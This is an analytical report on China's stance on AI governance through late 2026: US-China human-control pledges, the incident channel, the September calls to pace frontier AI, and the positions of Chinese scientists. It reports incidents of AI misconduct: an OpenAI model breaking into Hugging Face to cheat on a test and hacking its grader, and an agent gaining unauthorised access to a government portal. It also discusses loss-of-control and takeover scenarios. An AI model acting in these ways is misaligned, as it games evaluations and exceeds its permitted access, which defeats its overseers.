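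In Lima on 16 November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments published the commitment. The commitment was new for China. Six months earlier, The Korea Economic Daily had reported that Washington had promised this in 2022 and that Beijing had never said anything similar. The American analyst Paul Scharre told the newspaper that strict human control of nuclear weapons was an easy step toward an agreement on military AI.

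The commitment to keep humans in control of the decision to launch nuclear weapons is easy to make because no nuclear power wants a machine to start a war on its behalf. It also covers only the decision to launch, not the information behind it. If an AI system in an early-warning centre mistook a satellite launch for an attack, and a president with eight minutes to decide ordered a strike, both countries would still have kept their word because a human made the decision. The two leaders also did not agree on any way to check what the other side's systems do.

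Xi reportedly went further two years later, when he met Biden's successor, Donald Trump, in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 during the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" and that no major operation should begin without human involvement, The Straits Times reported.

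These are three different rules. The first covers every military decision, down to a drone's choice of target, while the second covers only major actions. The third covers only the start of those actions, so a commander could order an attack and leave the rest to machines. "Involved" is also a weak requirement, since an officer who approves a computer's recommendation every ten seconds would meet it.

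VOA reports that the understanding appears in no written statement released after the talks, so there is no text to settle which rule the leaders meant. Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, did issue a joint declaration in Shenzhen that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026), but this repeats a Cold War formula. The Chinese account of what Xi told Trump is broader and vaguer than Bessent's. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as reporting that Xi said the two countries should prevent AI's security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is compatible with Bessent's version, but the quoted part does not mention the military.

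Bessent may have reported the conversation accurately, but he was also presenting it to an American audience as one of the trip's main achievements. Until a Chinese official confirms the military part, it is safer to treat it as an American account of a private exchange than as a Chinese commitment.

Neither the Chinese nor the American military is acting as though it has accepted a tight limit. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an opponent does. He fears that without clear rules on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure will simply do what the AI recommends. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) notes that the Pentagon announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones.

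### The dialogue and incident channel with the United States

China and the United States first held formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as Biden and Xi had agreed the previous November. China sent officials from the foreign ministry, the science and industry ministries, the NDRC, the CAC and the Party's foreign affairs office. Each side explained its view of the risks and its rules. China also objected to American restrictions, according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). The two governments did not hold a second round under Biden.

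Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson said afterwards that they had agreed to hold government talks on AI. Researchers at Fudan University noted that diplomats and science officials had run the 2024 talks, but trade negotiators were now doing most of the coordination. The researchers saw a practical advantage in this, because the trade teams met often and had a working relationship. They also expected the talks to lean towards trade questions such as export controls. Bessent's prominence since then suggests that they were right at least about the trade negotiators' role.

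The firmest result came from Xi's state visit to Washington in September. The White House published its account on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own a day later. The table compares the AI passages from both accounts, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | AI |
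| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree to establish it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish a communication channel | Agreement to establish a communication channel |

The texts match closely, unlike those in May. Liu found in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* that Washington had then advertised a list of deals while Beijing advertised a doctrine, and that they meant different things by "stability".

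The largest difference in September was over what to call AI. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for all AI. Beijing kept writing "AI", though its foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference could matter if somebody later read the American text literally, since a channel limited to incidents involving superintelligence in the usual sense would not yet cover any incidents.

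More important, neither text defines an incident, specifies which office should answer, or sets a time limit for a warning. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what would be serious enough to justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other.

A channel like this could still be valuable. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. If an American agent did the same to a Chinese ministry during a crisis over Taiwan, officials in Beijing might well mistake it for an American government attack. An early call from Washington could prevent a mistaken retaliation, but American officials would have to admit that a company had lost control of its software, and perhaps reveal something about what the software can do. Chinese officials would face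 the same decision about disclosure if the agent were Chinese, and they work in a more secretive system.

A channel for AI incidents also depends on the recipient answering, and China has tended to close such lines when they would be most useful. In August 2022, Beijing cancelled several military channels because the speaker of the US House of Representatives had visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two governments at least addressed this problem at the September summit, where they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

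In a 10 November speech on Washington's aims for the November round, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as reported in Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). That would bring practical work on frontier safety into the talks. Six days later the Commerce Department restricted China's access to rented chips. Beijing threatened countermeasures, but the Shenzhen meeting went ahead. China had also complained about chip controls at the Geneva talks, so it seems willing to discuss AI risk while the controls remain in place, even as it objects to them.

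Few public results came from Shenzhen. Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", in remarks collected by Frudd of The Epoch Times. The White House did not respond when the newspaper asked for more. By early December, neither government appears to have published an account of an exchange on model testing or announced that the incident channel was working. It is also unclear whether the leaders' conversation was meant to count as the November round. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

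The United States is also an obstacle to firmer limits. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". Xi was more cautious at the White House, saying that the two countries had the capability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", so a Chinese proposal for a binding limit would not have won his support.

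### Principles, procedures and ceilings

These commitments differ in what they demand. A principle is a statement of aims that leaves each government to decide how to meet them. A procedure is an arrangement for governments to meet, vote, pay or warn one another. A binding ceiling on capability would forbid anyone to build AI above a certain level, defined by computing power, dangerous abilities or some other measure.

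| Item | China's part | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on fully autonomous weapons, 2018 | Supported a ban on use, narrowly defined | Would be a binding limit on use; never adopted |
| REAIM call to action, February 2023 | Endorsed | Principle |
| Security Council statement, July 2023 | Made | Principle |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Proposed | Principle |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Principle, with a plan to meet again |
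| UN capacity-building resolution, July 2024 | Sponsored | Principle |
| Human control of nuclear use, November 2024 | Agreed with the United States | Principle |
| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | Proposed, signed and ratified | Procedure |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Agreed with the United States | Procedure |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | Agreed, on the American account | Principle, unwritten |

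Some of these could go in another row. The nuclear commitment is much more precise than the other principles, and one might call it a limit on use, although it doesn't legally bind either country. WAICO's agreement will bind its members once it takes effect, but its binding rules are about money, votes and withdrawal.

None of these limits caps how capable AI can become. The two that come closest, on nuclear launches and autonomous weapons, restrict only how militaries use AI. Beijing has therefore accepted no international limit that would slow a Chinese AI company, as one would expect from a government that sees AI as a main source of growth.

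China has not accepted a ceiling, but that doesn't prove it would refuse one. The United States has not accepted one either, and no government has put a draft treaty containing one in front of China. The table shows that China moved from signing almost entirely statements of principle in 2023 to setting up an organisation, WAICO, and a line for reporting accidents by 2026. Procedures are easier to check than principles, because it is possible to check whether WAICO's Council meets and whether somebody in Beijing answers the line.

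## Calls to slow frontier AI, and why Beijing refuses

In September 2026 the heads of several American AI companies called for a limit on the pace of frontier AI development, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that a worldwide limit would need China's cooperation. The Chinese foreign ministry responded twice in two days without explicitly refusing.

### The September exchange

The calls to slow frontier AI followed an accident in July, when an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's servers to cheat on a test. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories then signed a petition asking Washington to help "pace" the industry, according to *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026).

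In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had assigned them and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The attack did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

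He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance".

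Under this plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and the evaluators would confirm it. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He now believes an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for just over two weeks, and that its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed an industry-wide slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety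 debate*.

The *Global Times* editorial that called the essay a "Cold War playbook" followed on 13 September. According to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026), the newspaper also accused Amodei of wanting to "strangle" Chinese AI first, to widen the gap, and only then negotiate a slowdown with Beijing. The means it listed were a ban on selling China powerful chips and chipmaking machines, action against distillation, and tighter security to stop the theft of model weights.

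The foreign ministry first responded on 14 September, when a reporter asked spokesperson Guo Jiakun about the calls for a slowdown and about Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatens American national security. In the English version that most foreign media used, Guo condemned "fearmongering", which sounds like a dismissal of the dangers of AI. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) presents the remark only as a response to the calls for a slowdown. Global Times translated the same phrase as "spreading threat narratives". On that reading, Guo was objecting to talk of a Chinese threat and may not have been commenting on the dangers of AI at all.

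Guo's written statement of 15 September makes the second reading more plausible. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports him as saying that Beijing took the risks of AI seriously and that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone. He pointed to version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, published the day before. He also called for safeguards against loss of control, citing the speed of AI, and this is close to Amodei's starting point.

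Guo did not address whether that speed was itself a problem, or whether China would slow down if the United States did. Beijing's refusal is therefore partly an inference from the tone of the first answer, the state media, and what happened next. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) notes that neither government agreed to slow anything down when Xi visited Washington later that month. Mint, drawing on Bloomberg, reported that Chinese executives had generally not advocated slower development as a safety measure.

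### The argument against slowing down

The ministry's two answers are too short to contain a full argument, but together with the state-media commentary they make one.

| Step in the argument | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| AI development serves all humanity | Foreign ministry, 14 September |
| Its risks call for better safeguards and shared rules | Foreign ministry, 15 September |
| The Americans who want a slowdown also want to deny China chips | *Global Times* and *China Daily* |
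| A slowdown would therefore lock in an American lead | *Global Times* and *China Daily* |

The hostile arguments came from newspapers, while officials kept to milder ones. The ministry has often attacked chip controls, but it did not connect them with the slowdown in these two answers.

The Guardian reported on 20 September that Beijing holds the last view in the table, citing Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the technology research firm Omdia, who said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes him as calling AI a "core sovereignty capability". The Greek news site Enikos, summarising the Guardian's report, adds that Su thinks Beijing does not want to risk its progress in closing the gap, and sees the calls as an attempt to make the American advantage permanent. Su is an outside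 analyst and may have based his opinion partly on the same editorials, but his account fits what Chinese officials have said about AI and growth for years.

State media also questioned the Americans' motives. *China Daily* called the essay and the support for it a "coordinated play" to blunt China's progress, win favourable policies in Washington and keep investors enthusiastic, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told Global Times that cheap Chinese open models were threatening Anthropic's business. Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) pointed out that the companies calling for a slowdown were still adding computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares.

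Those facts are a good reason to ask for more than promises, but they do not show that the danger is invented, since a company can profit from a true warning. OpenAI's pause is also hard to explain as marketing alone, because pausing training badly hurts a company whose rivals are still working.

### Benefits and safeguards

Amodei would accept the first step in the table. He opens his essay with the hope that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the benefits, delay would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and many of them might be in poor countries with few doctors.

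But "AI development serves everyone" is about the whole technology, while a pace limit would apply only to new frontier models. Beijing would need to show that the benefit of getting the next models a year sooner outweighs the added risk, and Guo doesn't try to show this in either answer.

The step about safeguards is more convincing, because slowing every frontier model is a blunt way to deal with a few dangerous abilities. A regulator might do better to test for those abilities and restrict only the models that have them. That would be enough only if safeguards can keep up, and Amodei argues that they no longer can.

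The two approaches also overlap. If a company must pass a safety test before it can release or extend a model, and passing takes six months, the test has slowed the company down. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia, a consultancy in Beijing, told the Guardian that Amodei and the Chinese government had more common ground than people might assume. He noted that Framework 3.0 covers autonomous agents and the possibility of an AI system improving itself.

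The real disagreement may be about timing. In *China is scared of AI* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argues that Chinese companies are also working on recursive self-improvement, but they have less computing power, are progressing more slowly, and believe take-off is still a long way off. Chinese policymakers seem to agree, and if they see no crisis coming, they have little reason to give up growth to prevent one.

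This reasoning is incomplete, because a shortage of chips may delay a take-off in China but not in the United States. If an American company lost control of a swarm like the one Amodei describes, Chinese networks would be as exposed as anyone's. Chinese officials could therefore believe that their own companies are years from danger and still want the Americans to slow down. A pace limit that applied only to models more capable than China's would suit them quite well.

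### Who would gain from a slowdown

The step about chips is true of Amodei, and Beijing did not have to infer his aim because he published it. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* quotes him as wanting democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". He also says one advantage of coordinated pacing is that American companies could slow down without "sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

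The chip curbs are also an integral part of Amodei's plan. As Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?*, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. If the Alibaba manager's figure of 100 days is right, American companies acting alone could gain about three months for safety work, far less than the year or two Amodei hopes for. To get the rest, they need either China's agreement or a bigger lead, and Amodei wants to use chip controls to widen the lead.

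In May, before it supported a slowdown, Anthropic published a paper on AI leadership in 2028 in which its preferred future had the United States 12 to 24 months ahead of China. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) lists the policies Anthropic recommended, including tighter chip controls and penalties for distillation. A Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that the safety argument had been attached to an existing campaign. But Anthropic had openly asked for the curbs in May and did not need to invent a danger to ask again in September, which counts against the idea that the safety argument was a disguise.

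Other supporters of a slowdown fit the description less well. The posts by Altman and Musk that The Indian Express quotes do not mention chips. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, wants an immediate and indefinite international halt to frontier development, which would stop American companies first because they are ahead.

Whether a slowdown would lock in the American lead depends on how it worked. Suppose that Chinese companies are 100 days behind:

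- If only American companies slow down, the Chinese catch up.
- If both sides halve their speed, the gap in ability stays the same, but the Chinese now need 200 days to reach the present American level.
- If both sides accept a ceiling at the present American level, the Chinese reach it in 100 days and the lead disappears.
- If chip controls first stretch the lead to two years and both sides then halve their speed, the Chinese are stuck a long way behind.

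The *Global Times* described the last case, which is the best version of the Chinese objection. Amodei's plan is closer to that case than to a ceiling, because he writes about limiting the *rate* of progress and also wants the controls. But a different kind of slowdown would help China, and state media rejected slowdowns in general without asking for better terms.

A slowdown that froze the gap between American and Chinese models would lock in only a very small American lead. Hajdari cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the best American model only 39 points, or 2.7%, ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. The points look like ratings from head-to-head comparisons, and on the usual scale for such ratings, a 39-point lead means users would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100.

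The figure is only a rough guide to the gap. Rankings of this kind measure which answers people like, and people can like a model that is not very good at AI research, where a lead would matter most. The comparison was also six months old by September. Still, if the gap is narrow, Beijing cannot easily argue both that its companies have nearly caught up and that freezing the present positions would be a disaster for them. Its better argument is that a country closing a gap quickly expects to draw level soon, and would lose that prospect if everyone slowed down together.

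Trump's reaction fits poorly with the Chinese argument that the slowdown is an American plan to hold China down, since an American president might be expected to like such a plan. He instead called fears about AI a "hoax" and, according to Mint, suggested that China could be among those who wanted development to stop. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said in remarks that The Straits Times published.

President Trump and the Chinese state press both opposed a slowdown because they thought the other country would gain from it. The same slowdown could not give each country an advantage over the other, so Trump was probably thinking of one that bound only American companies, and the *Global Times* of one that came with chip controls.

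### A mutual slowdown without chip curbs

A fairer offer would be a slowdown that bound both countries equally, that each could verify, and that came with no new export controls. It would remove the Chinese argument's point about chips and weaken its point about the American lead. Beijing could still argue that safeguards are enough and that developing AI quickly helps the economy.

Neither of the foreign ministry's September answers addresses this offer, and the evidence on how Beijing might reply is mixed. Guo's remark that no country can find solutions alone is consistent with a joint limit, at least one set through the United Nations. *China Daily* wrote that the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", and runaway AI fits that description. But Chan's account suggests that Beijing would refuse even fair terms, because it does not think the danger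 is close and its companies want to move faster. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says in the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. Even an equal limit, which would not single out China, would restrict that progress.

Washington has not asked Beijing to slow frontier AI. In September, Trump did not want a slowdown and was open to selling China some chips, while Amodei wanted a slowdown and no sales of advanced chips to China. No leading American figure was offering both restraint and chips. Beijing could therefore reject Amodei's proposal, which was unattractive and came from a private citizen, knowing that the American government had rejected it too.

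Many Americans nevertheless assume they know how China would answer the fairer offer. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) says he often hears the argument that America must slow down but can't unless China does, and that China won't, so America can't. The claim that China won't slow down is the weak point, because the evidence for it comes mostly from reactions to a plan designed to keep China behind. The claim may well be true, but a direct proposal from one government to the other would test it much better.

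### What verification would require

The two governments would first have to agree on what to limit. The computing power used to train a model is the easiest thing to check. A training run of 10^26 operations, the figure in China's draft export controls, would keep about 90,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips busy for a month at the typical 40% of top speed. The chips and their cooling would draw more than 100 megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites and electricity companies. Inspectors would need a list of large data centres, a count of the chips in them, and a way to tell whether those chips were training a new model or serving customers.

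The threshold would determine which companies have to slow down. A limit of 10^26 operations, about five times the largest known Chinese training run, would probably bind only American companies at first. A limit low enough to bind Chinese companies too would cover many more projects and require many more inspections.

Computing power is also an imperfect measure of the danger that worries Amodei. If AI systems do the research, a laboratory can progress by finding better methods, without a single enormous training run. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest that pacing should mean setting thresholds for when automated AI research becomes dangerous and then moving resources away from the riskiest work. To check that laboratories in another country were doing this, inspectors would have to know what their computers and staff were doing from day to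 day.

Amodei's embedded evaluators could do this inside a company that welcomes them, but placing American evaluators in Chinese companies would be much harder. After the secrecy that reportedly surrounded DeepSeek in 2025, Chinese officials seem very unlikely to give an American evaluator an employee's access. Washington would be similarly wary of Chinese evaluators. Amodei wants tighter security against the theft of model weights, and a foreign inspector with enough access to check a model might also be able to copy it.

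Engineers may find ways around this, such as devices that report how a chip is being used without revealing the model. Fist and colleagues want the United States to speed up work on technology that would let "mutually distrustful parties" make agreements, which implies that the technology is not yet good enough. Their plan for verification is careful, but they also recommend extending America's lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. Chinese commentators cite that ambition as proof of bad faith.

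American distrust begins with enforcement. In an earlier essay Amodei wrote that he could not see how to persuade authoritarian countries to stop, because the technology is so valuable and there is no way to make them keep their word. In September he added that projects tied to the Communist Party would run alignment risks (the risk that a model pursues goals its makers did not intend) that American companies were "carefully preventing". The claim is odd in an essay prompted by an American accident, and he acknowledges that milder incidents had happened at Anthropic.

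He may still be right that Chinese labs do less safety work. Hajdari cites industry observers who say that many of these labs lack the computing power for extensive safety training and have concentrated on raw capability. Tighter chip controls could make this worse, which somewhat supports the *Global Times* editorial's claim that excluding China raises the risk of loss of control. But the controls also slow the growth of capabilities that would make a loss of control serious, so their overall effect is uncertain.

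Schaefer also doubts that Beijing would be open about a major security incident. She thinks only such an incident could change its mind about releasing open models, but, judging by its handling of COVID-19, she thinks it would shut outsiders out and withhold the details. An agreement would depend on those details.

China has its own reasons to distrust the United States. Trump said after the September summit that he still intended to outpace China, and two months later his administration restricted chip rentals. A Chinese negotiator could expect the United States to use any pause to pull further ahead, or a later president to abandon the agreement. Bauschard adds that if the American lead became overwhelming, Beijing might think it was running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that Chinese leaders might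 act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before such a lead became permanent.

Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, voiced some of this distrust in a widely read post on 13 September. He wrote that he expected AI to match his programming skill within a year, but that he kept working because other companies' models would replace him even if he stopped. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates the post, in which Liu says he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". A mutual slowdown would be one way out of that race, but Liu also wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI with everyone, and that he especially did not want Anthropic to control it.

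## Chinese scientists and scholars: three positions

The senior scientists and scholars who advise the Chinese government have argued about the dangers of AI for years, and they fall roughly into three groups. Some put development first and would restrict only AI systems that are dangerous in themselves. Others favour "agile governance", meaning rules that regulators revise as the technology changes. A smaller group warns that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that nobody yet knows how to keep it safe. The groups overlap. For example, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, a leading advocate of agile governance, has also signed warnings about catastrophe.

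### The Hong Kong forum of 2 December 2026

Advocates of putting development first and advocates of agile governance both spoke at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum, which Tsinghua, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) and the National University of Singapore held at HKUST on 2 December 2026.

The opening speeches at the 2026 International Forum on AI Cooperation and Governance in Hong Kong were mild. Harry Shum, who chairs HKUST's council, said the question about AI had shifted from what it can do to what it should do. He wanted governments to turn general principles into clear laws, responsibilities and working standards, as Xinhua reported. Paul Lam, Hong Kong's secretary for justice, recommended the city as a bridge between the mainland and the rest of the world. The programme also included two high-level dialogues and four panels, according to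 Legal Daily's *“2026人工智能合作与治理国际论坛”在香港举行* (2026).

The panels discussed whether to slow frontier AI. Two days earlier, Amodei and Altman had published essays saying that their companies had slowed some internal work. On 3 December, the South China Morning Post reported how the Chinese panellists had responded to them. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises the newspaper's report.

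Gao Wen directs Peng Cheng Laboratory, a research centre in Shenzhen, and sits on a national strategic advisory committee on AI. "Development is paramount," he said, adding that nobody should restrict AI "simply because of one concern or another" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Gao wanted regulators to concentrate on making AI systems trustworthy. He said they should restrict only systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

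Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, not powerful people with vested interests. He described AI as an engineering system that people build, not an uncontrollable force of nature. He pointed to civil aviation as a model, since it has strict safety rules and still innovates. He also called for mandatory reporting of AI incidents.

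The aviation comparison supports more restriction than Gong seems to want. A new airliner can't carry passengers until regulators certify its design, which takes years, and market forces don't set the date. Regulators can also ground a whole fleet, as China did with Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019, before any other country. By that standard, Amodei's proposal in his latest essay to wait 60 to 90 days before deploying new AI capabilities is rather lenient.

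The comparison with aircraft is also weaker than it looks, because engineers design an aircraft part by part and can usually explain its behavior. Companies train large models on huge amounts of data and often can't explain why they behave as they do.

Xue, who moderated the session, came close to making this objection himself. He warned that the companies behind the leading models may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. The panellists agreed that the industry is already dealing with recursive self-improvement, so they saw this as a current concern.

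They also saw room for cooperation with Washington. Gong suggested that the two governments agree on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents each must report, so that their new incident channel works. The September summit texts had left both points open. His suggestion was the most practical one reported from the forum, but there was no clear sign that either government would take it up. The newspaper noted that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the subject in Shenzhen in November.

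Kanchwala's headline calls the speakers "Chinese leaders", which is too strong for a laboratory director and an institute head. The Chinese state press paid little attention to the dispute. Neither Xinhua nor the *People's Daily* overseas edition, whose report Legal Daily reprinted, mentioned Gao, Gong or the calls for a slowdown. State media would probably have carried the remarks if Beijing had wanted to use the forum to reject the two essays.

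### Agile governance

The first argument for agile governance is that international rules take years to negotiate, while AI changes by the month or even the week. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) make this point in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity*, a study they led for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation with close ties to the CAC. They add that breakthroughs are hard to predict, so a regulator who writes detailed rules in advance may well target the wrong thing.

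They propose three remedies:

- Governments and companies would share information about frontier capabilities and safety incidents, and publish regular joint tests of frontier models.
- Standards bodies would review AI safety standards on a fixed schedule, and the major economies would accept one another's test results for high-risk uses.
- Countries would build common testing platforms, data sets and risk-assessment tools.

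Regulators depend on incident reports to learn what they need to revise. For example, if a hospital reports that an AI agent changed patients' records without permission, the regulator asks whether other hospitals have had the same problem, issues guidance, and makes that guidance binding if the problem returns.

The study counts about 400 AI incidents worldwide in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024. The figures come from an OECD monitor that collects news stories, so some of the rise must reflect growing press interest. News stories also miss accidents that companies keep quiet, which is a good argument for Gong's mandatory reporting.

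Xue is fairly relaxed about misuse. At a panel in Beijing in March 2024, he said that developers should be encouraged to publish open-source models and that anyone who intends to do evil "will always find a way" (translated in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?*, Bit Wise, 2024). He thought it more important to build a system for catching people who abuse technology. That approach makes sense when a criminal misuses a chatbot, but it offers much less protection against a model that goes wrong by itself.

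Some Chinese safety researchers doubt that regulators can safely rely on learning from accidents. In Global Times' *Trustworthiness key battleground in next phase of AI devt*, published in November 2026, Dong Yinpeng of the safety company Fangcun AI calls finding flaws in finished systems and then fixing them "increasingly inadequate". Dong says some models have already proved capable of carrying out attacks on their own, and that waiting for damage could have severe consequences. He Jifeng, a computer scientist at East China Normal University, wants developers to build in safety throughout research and development, partly with formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a program behaves as intended.

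Dong's company has a commercial interest in more safety work, but he is right that regulators can improve a rule after each accident only if the accidents are small enough to learn from. Supporters of agile governance would answer that joint testing should catch the worst dangers before any accident. It might, but Xue's warning in Hong Kong is a reason to doubt that the tests are good enough.

### Warnings of catastrophe

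Andrew Yao of Tsinghua is the only Turing Award winner in China, and Xi has praised his work in a public letter. At the World AI Conference in July 2024, Yao said that people had found a way to create "a new species" far more powerful than themselves. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) quotes him as adding, "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." He expected the destruction to come either from the nature of the machines or from malicious people.

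Zeng Yi, who wants safety to come first in work on superintelligence, warned the UN Security Council in 2023 that advanced AI might cause human extinction. He and several other Chinese academics and industry figures also signed a one-sentence statement that year from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

More detailed statements came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that Yao helps convene. In Oxford in October 2023, the participants called for coordinated action to stop uncontrolled frontier development from "posing unacceptable risks to humanity". In Beijing the following March, they drafted a list of red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Xue has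 signed two of the group's first three statements. He and Yao also helped write a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of control over autonomous AI.

Other senior scientists share some of this worry but differ over the remedy. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes three of them:

- Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), signed the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause work on models larger than GPT-4 for six months. By 2025 he preferred to speed up defences. One should not blunt a spear because it is too sharp, he said, but build stronger shields.
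- Zhou Bowen, head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposes a "45° law". On a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other, progress should follow a line at 45 degrees, so that the two rise equally.
- Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, one of the founders of AI research in China, sees a built-in conflict between intelligence and obedience, because an intelligent machine needs some freedom. He said in 2022 that people had "already lost control" of AI while it was still rudimentary.

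Huang has not clearly abandoned his support for a pause, but his change of emphasis brings him close to the government, which also prefers better safeguards to slower development. BAAI has produced little safety research, as Logogram notes, so it is not building many of these safeguards itself, while Zhou's laboratory does much more safety research.

Zhou's law has the awkward implication that developers may have to accept a pace limit. If capability has run ahead of safety, as he often says it has, a developer can get back to the line by speeding up safety research or by holding capability back. If the safety research doesn't arrive in time, only holding capability back is left. The law is also hard to apply, because nobody has a unit for measuring safety, let alone one that matches a unit of capability.

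Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founding chairman, focuses on how much AI developers spend on safety. At the 2024 panel in Beijing, he said he had heard that 95% of research and development spending on nuclear power equipment goes to safety. He asked whether AI developers shouldn't spend at least 10% or 15%, since their technology "may also lead to human extinction".

### What Gao's exception concedes

Gao accepts limits on AI systems that rewrite their own goals, which are very close to what Yao and Zeng fear. He therefore accepts that some dangers justify holding AI back, even though development is "paramount". His exception also overlaps substantially with the Beijing red line on self-improvement, because an AI system that builds its own successor can give it different goals, even if the original system never changes its own.

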